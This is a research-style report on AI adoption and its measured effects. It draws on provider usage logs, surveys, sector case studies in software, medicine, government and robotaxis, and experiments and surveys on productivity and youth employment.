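A country's score is its share of use divided by its share of people, so a country with 2 percent of the people and 6 percent of the use scores 3. In August 2025, Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.57, the United States 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of all use. Across countries, 1 percent more output per working-age person was associated with about 0.7 percent more use per person.

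These scores rank countries by their use of Claude, which may differ from their overall use of AI. A country where most people prefer ChatGPT or a local product will score low even if everyone there uses AI daily. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude everywhere. The scores are more useful for following one country over time, if Claude's share of the local market doesn't change much.

Use became more evenly spread across the United States but slightly more concentrated among countries. In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24 percent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, down from 30 percent the previous August. The share for the top 20 countries rose from 45 to 48 percent. In January, Anthropic had projected that the states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, but in March it changed this to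 five to nine years. Because the projection changed so much after one more round of data, it is a poor basis for naming a year.

Use is also concentrated in a few kinds of task. Computing tasks made up 36 percent of conversations on Claude.ai in August 2025 and 35 percent in February 2026. In the 2025 data, the most common fifth of task categories accounted for about 87 percent of conversations. The figure was nearly 90 percent for the API (application programming interface), through which companies build Claude into their own software.

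The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 19 percent in February 2026. Other changes may explain this drop without AI having spread into new work. Some coding moved to Claude Code, an agent for programmers whose traffic appears in the API data. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. New users asked about sports results and the weather, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. Almost every task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier sample.

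Anthropic also reports that 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks "performed using Claude". The jobs counted are entries in the O*NET catalogue. Accountancy can qualify if a few hundred people have asked Claude to do accountants' tasks, even if none of those people are accountants and most accountants still do everything by hand. The figure gives some indication of the range of work people try with Claude, but very little of how much of the work in those jobs involves it.

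### Delegation and assistance

Surveys of adoption rarely distinguish between handing a task to AI and doing it with AI's help. Anthropic does so by having a model classify the exchange between the user and Claude into one of five patterns, which Anthropic groups as "automation" or "augmentation".

| Pattern | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little further exchange | Automation |
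| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and responds to the results as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for comments on the user's own work | Augmentation |

The request "Translate this document" is directive. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop, which counts as automation even though the user stays involved. The directive share is closer to what most people would mean by delegating a whole task.

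That share rose from 27 percent of Claude.ai conversations in late 2024 to 39 percent in August 2025, according to Appel and colleagues. Automation as a whole reached 49 percent and exceeded augmentation for the first time. In the API data, 77 percent of exchanges were automation and 12 percent augmentation. The difference between the two products is unsurprising, because companies that build Claude into their software usually want an answer without a conversation.

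The exact levels depend on which model classifies the data. When the researchers ran the August data through an older version of Claude, automation on Claude.ai was 45 percent instead of 49. Directive use still rose clearly with the older model, so the increase was probably real, but a change of classifier alone could produce a four-point difference between two editions.

The rise did not continue. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that augmentation was back to 52 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026. Anthropic also found that automation fell sharply in the API data over those months, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

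Even if automation's share of sessions really fell in both chat and the API, it could still rise overall if work moved to the API, where people delegate more. Suppose chat accounts for 80 of every 100 sessions, with automation in half of them, and the API accounts for the other 20, with automation in 80 percent. Overall, automation makes up 56 percent. If it then falls to 45 percent in chat and 75 percent in the API, but the API grows to 60 of every 100 sessions, the overall share rises to 63 percent. Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, so the chat figures alone are a bad guide to the trend.

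The June 2026 edition measures delegation more directly, by rating on a scale from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in chat and Cowork, its agent for other office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

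Better models explain only some of this. Claude Code users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, in 54 percent of sessions, against 10 percent in chat and Cowork. Among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. So how much people delegate seems to depend a good deal on whether the product is built for it. A survey that measured only whether people use AI would count both blog writers the same way.

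In Anthropic's more recent data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier gave fewer one-off instructions and worked through tasks with it more often than newer users did. Countries with more use per person also showed less automation, even after Appel and colleagues allowed for differences in the tasks people brought. Both patterns are the opposite of what Anthropic suggested in 2025, that people might delegate more as they gain experience and learn to trust the system. However, neither comparison follows the same people over time. Early users may always have had harder work, and those who got little out of Claude had probably left before the data were collected.

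None of these measures shows how much work people do before and after the exchange. A lawyer who asks Claude for a draft contract in one message, then spends the afternoon correcting it in a word processor, has used Claude in a directive way. An API customer may send Claude's output straight to the public or have a clerk check every line. The 77 percent figure is good evidence that businesses ask for finished work, but it doesn't show how much of that work goes out unchecked.

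### The people behind the accounts

Logs can track changes that happen too quickly for people to report reliably in a quarterly survey. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously instead of one week at a time. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by 16 April they had dropped sharply. The personal share of conversations in chat and Cowork rises from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Because a large part of consumer use is unrelated to work, growth in a chatbot's total traffic is weak evidence about integration into firms.

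Logs are much worse at showing who the users are. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to usage data. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4 percent of US employment, and only 12 percent were women. The survey was voluntary and Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude, so its customers as a whole may be less skewed. Even so, generalising from Claude's users to the workforce would be rash. The logs also contain nothing about people who don't use AI or their reasons for not using it.

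The number of accounts also may not match the number of people. ChatGPT's stated total in September 2026 was 1.2 billion weekly users, but someone with separate logins for work and home may count twice, and a family that shares a login may count once. Adding several providers' totals increases the double counting, because many people use more than one provider. Some accounts may not belong to ordinary users. Utah had the second-highest use of Claude per person in the United States in August 2025, after the District of Columbia, but Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's use appeared to come from possible coordinated abuse. They believe that this did not drive their results.

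Both companies gain if investors and customers believe that AI use is widespread and valuable. Three of the five researchers on the ChatGPT study are OpenAI employees, and the other two worked on it as paid contractors. The growth figures are all relative to June 2025, so they show that use rose sevenfold but not how much use there was. Anthropic releases the aggregated data behind its reports and has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. This is an improvement, but outsiders still can't check the classifications against the original conversations.

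The companies have also published results that don't help their sales, such as the fall in automation and the slower spread between American states. The bias is more likely to come from what they choose to measure and release than from false numbers. Comparisons within one provider's records, such as between workers at the same firm or between two products in the same month, are safer to rely on than totals and growth rates that nobody else can reproduce.

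## Cases from software, medicine, government and road transport

Surveys and providers' logs contain little information about how organisations have adapted to AI, so the later stages of integration are easier to study in individual sectors. The oldest examples predate chatbots by decades.

### Machine learning before chatbots

Banks have screened card payments for fraud with neural networks since HNC Software released its Falcon system in 1992. Google added a machine-learning system, RankBrain, to its search ranking in 2015, and by late 2020 was using a language model on almost every search in English. Social networks and video sites order their feeds by predicting what each user will click on or watch. YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said in 2018 that more than 70 percent of the time people spent watching came from recommendations.

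Financial firms had also gone well beyond experiments. *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that two thirds of the 106 firms surveyed already used machine learning, most often to combat fraud and money laundering and in dealings with customers. Lenders had cause to be more careful with credit decisions, because US law requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. This is hard if a model combines hundreds of variables in ways its developers cannot easily explain.

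Society already depended on some of these systems before 2022. A bank has seconds to approve a card payment, and clerks could not take over if the fraud model failed. Few cardholders ever decided to use AI, because a bank or search company can install such a system once for all its customers. A chatbot, however, is of little use at work until each worker learns what to do with it. The older systems show that a society can come to depend on AI, but they are a poor guide to how fast generative AI will spread through offices.

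### Software

Software companies have gone furthest with generative AI. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75 percent of the company's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 25 percent. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

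Other companies have also published shares, which Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* collected in the spring of 2026. These shares measure different things.

| Company | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 80% | Lines merged into production code |
| Google | 75% | New code |
| Snap | over 65% | New code |
| Chime | 84% | Shipped code developed with AI assistance |
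| Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in its repositories and some projects |

Microsoft's figure may look low partly because a repository holds years of code that people wrote before they had AI tools. Anthropic's figures differ because they count different code. Its leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, including scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure covers only production code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90 percent claim.

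The 80 percent figure is Claude's share of the code, not the share of engineers' work that AI has taken over. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote four fifths of that, the remaining fifth is 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers are probably not typing more, because the remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that the company failed to attribute. But much of the rise in Claude's share could have come from extra code that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and people still choose the goals.

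Outside researchers have measured AI's share only for earlier years. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million changes by 200,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that the study estimated AI wrote 29 to 30 percent of Python functions from US contributors at the end of 2024. Google's claim of about a quarter at the time was therefore at least plausible.

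The outside evidence is thinner for later years. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found a sharp increase from mid-2025 in code changes attributable to AI tools. But the researchers selected projects that already had such changes, so their data can't show what share of all code AI writes. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the industry remains unmeasured. The nearest substitute is a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025.

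Google and Anthropic have at least reorganised their work around AI, and both describe engineers handing whole tasks to agents. It is less clear whether they depend on AI, since their engineers could presumably still write code by hand, though far more slowly.

Programmers adopted AI early largely because code is easy to check. A team can run automated tests in minutes and reverse a bad change, the material is already digital, and most software needs no regulator's approval. Even so, checking is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

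### Medicine

AI is common in American hospitals, though often as predictive models rather than chatbots. These models estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. The US health department's technology office, ASTP, reported in 2025 that 71 percent of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 66 percent of physicians used some form of AI in their practice, but only 21 percent used it for visit notes, charts or billing codes.

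Automated scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes or to work as usual. One product, Nabla, cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 percent relative to the control group, while Microsoft's product made no statistically significant difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits and reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes.

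The Permanente Medical Group in northern California reported that 7,260 of its physicians had used AI scribes in about 2.5 million patient encounters over 63 weeks, saving an estimated 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds per encounter. The total is large because the scribes were used so often. Doctors may still value being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

In medical imaging, counting approved AI products is far easier than measuring their use. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. Authorisation allows a company to sell a device, but hospitals may never buy it. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48 percent of 572 respondents said they used AI, though radiologists interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

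The best trial evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 105,000 women, software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist, who could see the software's assessment, read the lower-risk images, and two read those with the highest score. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that this approach cut the number of readings by 44 percent and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Extra detections can include cancers that would never have caused harm, so the number of cancers that emerge between screenings also matters. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026 found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

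The Swedish clinics changed who reads which images, so they count as having reorganised their work. A radiologist still looked at every image and decided whether to recall the woman. Most medical uses of AI elsewhere are closer to regular or occasional use, with a clinician checking each result.

Approval and liability do much to determine how quickly hospitals adopt AI. Software that helps to diagnose disease generally needs a regulator's permission and evidence that it works. A scribe that only drafts paperwork usually doesn't, so a hospital can introduce one much faster. In both cases the clinician is responsible for the outcome and has to check the software's output, which limits how much time it can save. Hospitals also have to connect each product to their record systems before it can access the data it needs.

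### Government

Since a 2020 executive order, US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the latest inventory, covering 56 agencies, lists 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. The rest were at earlier stages or otherwise not in use, so the full total is roughly double the number in use.

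Part of the growth may come from better record-keeping. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the increase reflected improved reporting or new uses. She answered, "It's probably both and also NASA". NASA's inventory had grown unusually fast. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), an earlier audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, found that AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

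An entry in a government AI inventory can represent a minor use. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists summarising meetings, sorting email and drafting documents with Microsoft's Copilot as separate uses, each with between 1 and 100 users. At the Justice Department, the trade publication MeriTalk counts 188 active uses among 315 entries, and about 62 percent of the deployed ones serve law enforcement. The FBI considers nine of its law-enforcement uses "high impact", a label that brings extra risk controls. One such system could affect more people's lives than hundreds of email assistants, but the inventory counts each system once.

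Britain's official evidence is older and suggests a slower start. The National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 that responded, 37 percent had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes, and 70 percent were piloting or planning it. Departments are also supposed to publish records of the algorithms they use in decisions about the public, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 such records in January 2025, too few to measure adoption by.

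Most government AI in both countries is therefore at the stages of access and occasional use, with a smaller number of systems embedded in regular operations. Brookings finds that US agencies differ widely in how much AI they have adopted and how quickly.

Old computer systems and poor access to data make it harder for governments to use AI. The UK Public Accounts Committee cited an estimate that 28 percent of central government's systems were outdated in 2024, and an AI tool is of little use if it can't reach the records it needs. US officials told GAO that they also struggled with federal rules, budgets and a shortage of technical resources. Agencies have a reason to start with lower-risk tasks such as writing meeting notes, because a wrong decision about someone's benefits or visa can end in court.

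### Road transport

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of delegation, because nobody sits behind the wheel. The largest US operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by the spring of 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by November.

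California requires operators to file data with the state every quarter, which provides a check on the company's account. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the previous weekly peak, in April. Ridership dipped between April and September, at about the time Waymo suspended freeway trips for more than two months.

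In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Cars drive empty to reach customers, and Hubbard suggests that Waymo may also have added vehicles faster than demand grew or been preparing new areas. A count of driverless miles would have shown 18 percent growth that quarter, even though rides fell 3 percent.

People also still help with the driving. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so on this evidence the need for help grows in proportion to the miles driven.

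Waymo's service remains tiny beside ordinary ride-hailing. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that Uber provides more than a million passenger trips an hour worldwide, so Uber provides as many in half an hour as Waymo did in a week in the spring of 2026. Waymo has delegated nearly all the driving within its service areas to AI, but in the transport system as a whole, driverless taxis are still at the stage of occasional use, and passengers who lose the service can call another car.

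Much of Waymo's progress has come from getting permission to operate. In California, an operator needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in them. Waymo asked the commission to let it serve more of the state and use a new vehicle, the Ojai (Huneycutt, 2026). After the commission approved the expansion in August 2026, the area on which Waymo reports grew from five counties to 18. Waymo said it would introduce the service gradually, so the 18 counties are mainly where it is allowed to operate rather than where it already carries passengers. Progress can be much slower in cities or states that have no rules for robotaxis (Claims Journal, 2026).

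Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, reports that California's motor vehicle department barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways in November 2026. Three of the cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway trips in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and continued testing with specialists at the wheel. Passengers in those cities could still book driverless rides on slower roads.

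Robotaxi companies need separate agreements to serve airports. Waymo serves the Las Vegas airport but, as of early November, not Los Angeles International, although it covers more than 210 square miles of the surrounding region.

A company can give a chatbot to another thousand employees in an afternoon, but robotaxi services need more physical equipment to expand. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in the spring of 2026, so its half a million weekly rides averaged roughly 24 per car per day. Carrying many more people will require more vehicles, depots and chargers, and drivers in San Diego County already complain that robotaxis occupy public charging stations.

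### Choosing cases by their success

Examples like these attract attention because they have gone unusually far. Google and Anthropic make the AI that writes their code, so they get the newest models first and employ people who know how to use them. Waymo is also unusual because it outlasted its rival Cruise. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, the state fully approved both companies' taxi services in San Francisco in August 2023, and Cruise stopped operating before the end of that year because of safety and regulatory problems.

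One company that runs taxis without drivers and another that merges mostly AI-written code show that organisations can work in these ways, but not how many others will follow. The Census Bureau's survey is a better guide to that, and only about a quarter of American firms in it reported any use of AI.

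## Measured effects on output, productivity and jobs

If firms have come to depend on AI, the effects should show in what they produce, how long the work takes and whom they employ. These effects are easiest to measure for a single task, because researchers can run experiments, and hardest for a whole economy, because interest rates, trade and much else change at the same time.

### Experiments with single tasks

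Most early studies found large gains. In studies summarised in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a set task 56 percent faster, and developers in field experiments produced 26 percent more on average. Customer-support workers became 14 to 15 percent more productive, and novices among them improved by 34 percent. In consulting, AI helped with some tasks but worsened results on others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, point out that most such estimates are for autocomplete and chatbots rather than AI agents.

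The gains from AI scribes in medicine were smaller. The better of the two scribes in the trial described earlier cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5 percent. If notes took up a fifth of a doctor's day, that would free about 2 percent of the day.

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The 16 developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do on their own mature open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, according to METR (2026), with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. These developers knew their code very well, so they probably had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

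METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

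METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that were assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, because the missing tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

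The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence of integration, since people who turn down paid work for that reason have started to depend on AI, or at least believe they have. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers would probably have stayed for the old rate.

A newer pilot avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models help more with at least one kind of work, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

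People's own estimates are a poor substitute for such experiments. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial involved different people, so both results could be right, but METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suspects that they were more cautious because they knew of the gap between perceived and measured gains.

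People spend some of the time that AI saves them dealing with its output. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked users of coding agents what had made them lose time. Of 67 substantive answers, 49 percent described wrong or poor output, 21 percent prompting and steering, and 18 percent checking. Users still reported large time savings overall, but the question about hours covered only their own tools, not time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. A programmer can therefore truthfully report saving time even when some of the work has shifted to colleagues.

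### From more code to finished software

The hidden burden on colleagues becomes visible when a whole company uses AI heavily. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

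The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, or 2.09 times as many. (This comparison uses the 564 developers with at least three active months.)

AI probably caused only part of the increase. To isolate that part, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the first use of AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% increase in output. About 12 percentage points of that came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with continued use.

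Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average increases of 14 and 18 percent, neither of which is significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. AI probably raised output at this company, but possibly by much less than the headline doubling.

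There is little sign that people split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers had no measure of how valuable the added code was. The gain was about 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This difference matters for banks, insurers and other firms that run on decades-old software.

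The larger change was in who reviewed the code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers also commented less, and they more often simply approved the code. By the stages set out at the start, this company had reorganised its work around AI, and it would struggle to go back to human review at the new volume.

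The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring but weak evidence of quality, because many defects never lead to a reversal. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes less favourable data from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. Across 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains did. The study that measured reversals was careful, but it covered one unusually well-equipped company, so it can't settle which pattern is more typical.

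Demirer and colleagues measured output at later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, when unrecorded use of such tools was less likely. The estimates below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

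| Stage of production | Output compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by a factor of 2.8, which is the 180 percent increase in coding activity that press accounts usually quote. The amount of software ready for users rose by 30 percent.

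The effect shrinks further once the software reaches the public. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but there was little change on a fourth marketplace, SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, but the data can't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

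The gain shrinks because each stage needs something AI has not made more plentiful. Suppose AI writes a new feature in an hour instead of a day. The programmer still has to read the code, a colleague has to review it, and someone has to decide whether customers want it and fix whatever it breaks. If the colleague is already busy, the feature is delayed until they have time to review the code.

Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort applied to it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. This is low, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the sums simple, and each equals 1 before AI, then

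output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. The gain falls to 9 percent after that output passes through a second stage of the same kind, and to 4 percent after a third. Ten times as much code would raise the first stage's output by 26 percent, and no amount of code could raise it by more than that.

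The limit rises only if AI also takes over the later stages or people get faster at them. At the company with the doubling target, automated review let far more code through. Whether software output keeps rising therefore depends a good deal on how much checking companies are willing to hand over to AI.

Some of the shrinkage may come from how output is measured. AI tends to write longer code, so 17.3 times as many lines probably wasn't 17.3 times as much work. Extra output is also often worth less than earlier output. Epoch AI, a research organisation, observes that engineers without AI would build less or build differently, so the time they would need to reproduce everything by hand overstates the time AI has saved them.

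The research on Python code on GitHub described earlier shows a similar gap. AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of functions in the United States, but *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that this increased code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Most of the AI-written functions must have replaced code that people would have written anyway.

Anthropic is a useful extreme case, because few firms can use AI more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the company's eightfold rise in merged code that researchers' output had more than doubled, assuming the code was of the same quality, though he notes that colleagues disagree. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, which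 are closer to a final product, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR spent 11 weeks investigating this acceleration and attributes most of it to AI. If METR is right, deep use of AI has clearly changed production at Anthropic, though by much less than staff believe it has changed their own work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

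### What executives report

Executives see a whole business rather than one stage of it, though they have to guess how the business would have done without AI. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

The same executives expect modest effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent, or less than half a percent a year, raise output by 0.8 percent, and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. Employees instead expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

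The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, gives higher estimates. *AI, productivity, and work*, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, reports on 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, who answered between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives stated how much AI changed output per worker, and the researchers also calculated an implied figure from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI.

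| AI's effect on output per worker | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly, mean | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Stated directly, median | 0% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment, mean | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Implied by revenue and employment, median | 0% | 0% |

The medians explain part of the difference from the four-country survey. According to *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (2026), at least half the firms reported no gain in 2025, while at least a quarter reported 3 percent or more. Sizeable gains at a minority of firms can raise the average to 1.8 percent even though the typical firm gained nothing.

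But the two surveys' results still differ, since a quarter of firms is well above one in ten. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the countries, the mix of firms or the wording of the questions. People with something to report about AI may also have been more likely to answer the CFO Survey, to which about a quarter of the main panel responded.

Baslandze and colleagues think the stated gains exceed the implied ones because AI has already improved quality and sped up work in ways that have not yet reached revenue, as happened with earlier technologies. Executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, as developers have. If the gains are only delayed, the implied figure should catch up with the stated one over the next few years, but the gap should persist if executives are overestimating.

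If anything, workers' reports support the lower figure. The share of working hours that Americans say AI saves them has risen by about half a percentage point a year, which is close to the implied gain of 0.6 percent. Both numbers depend on guesses, so the match could be a coincidence.

Small effects are to be expected given how little most firms spend on AI. Median AI spending per employee for 2026 was about $357 at firms with fewer than 500 employees and $258 at larger ones. More than half of a typical AI budget goes to subscriptions, services and training, and much less goes to developing in-house systems. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, spending on one AI tool reached $856 per developer per month. Few firms have yet paid for the kind of integration that produced the largest measured gains.

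### Employment

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is a relative decline in employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarised in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), found a decline of 16 percent among workers aged 22 to 25, concentrated in jobs where AI automates work rather than assists with it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 percent in an August 2026 update. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses online career profiles, applied the same design to its own data and found a gap of 20 percent for the youngest workers and 7 percent for workers of all ages.

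The 16 percent decline is relative to young workers in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 16 percent of the exposed jobs disappeared. If the number of young workers grew by 25 percent in less exposed occupations and by 5 percent in exposed ones, the relative decline would also be 16 percent, even though both groups had grown. The decline could reflect lay-offs, slower hiring or both.

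Danish records show no such effect. Esposito and Zhang report that Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in workers' earnings or recorded hours two years after chatbot adoption, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

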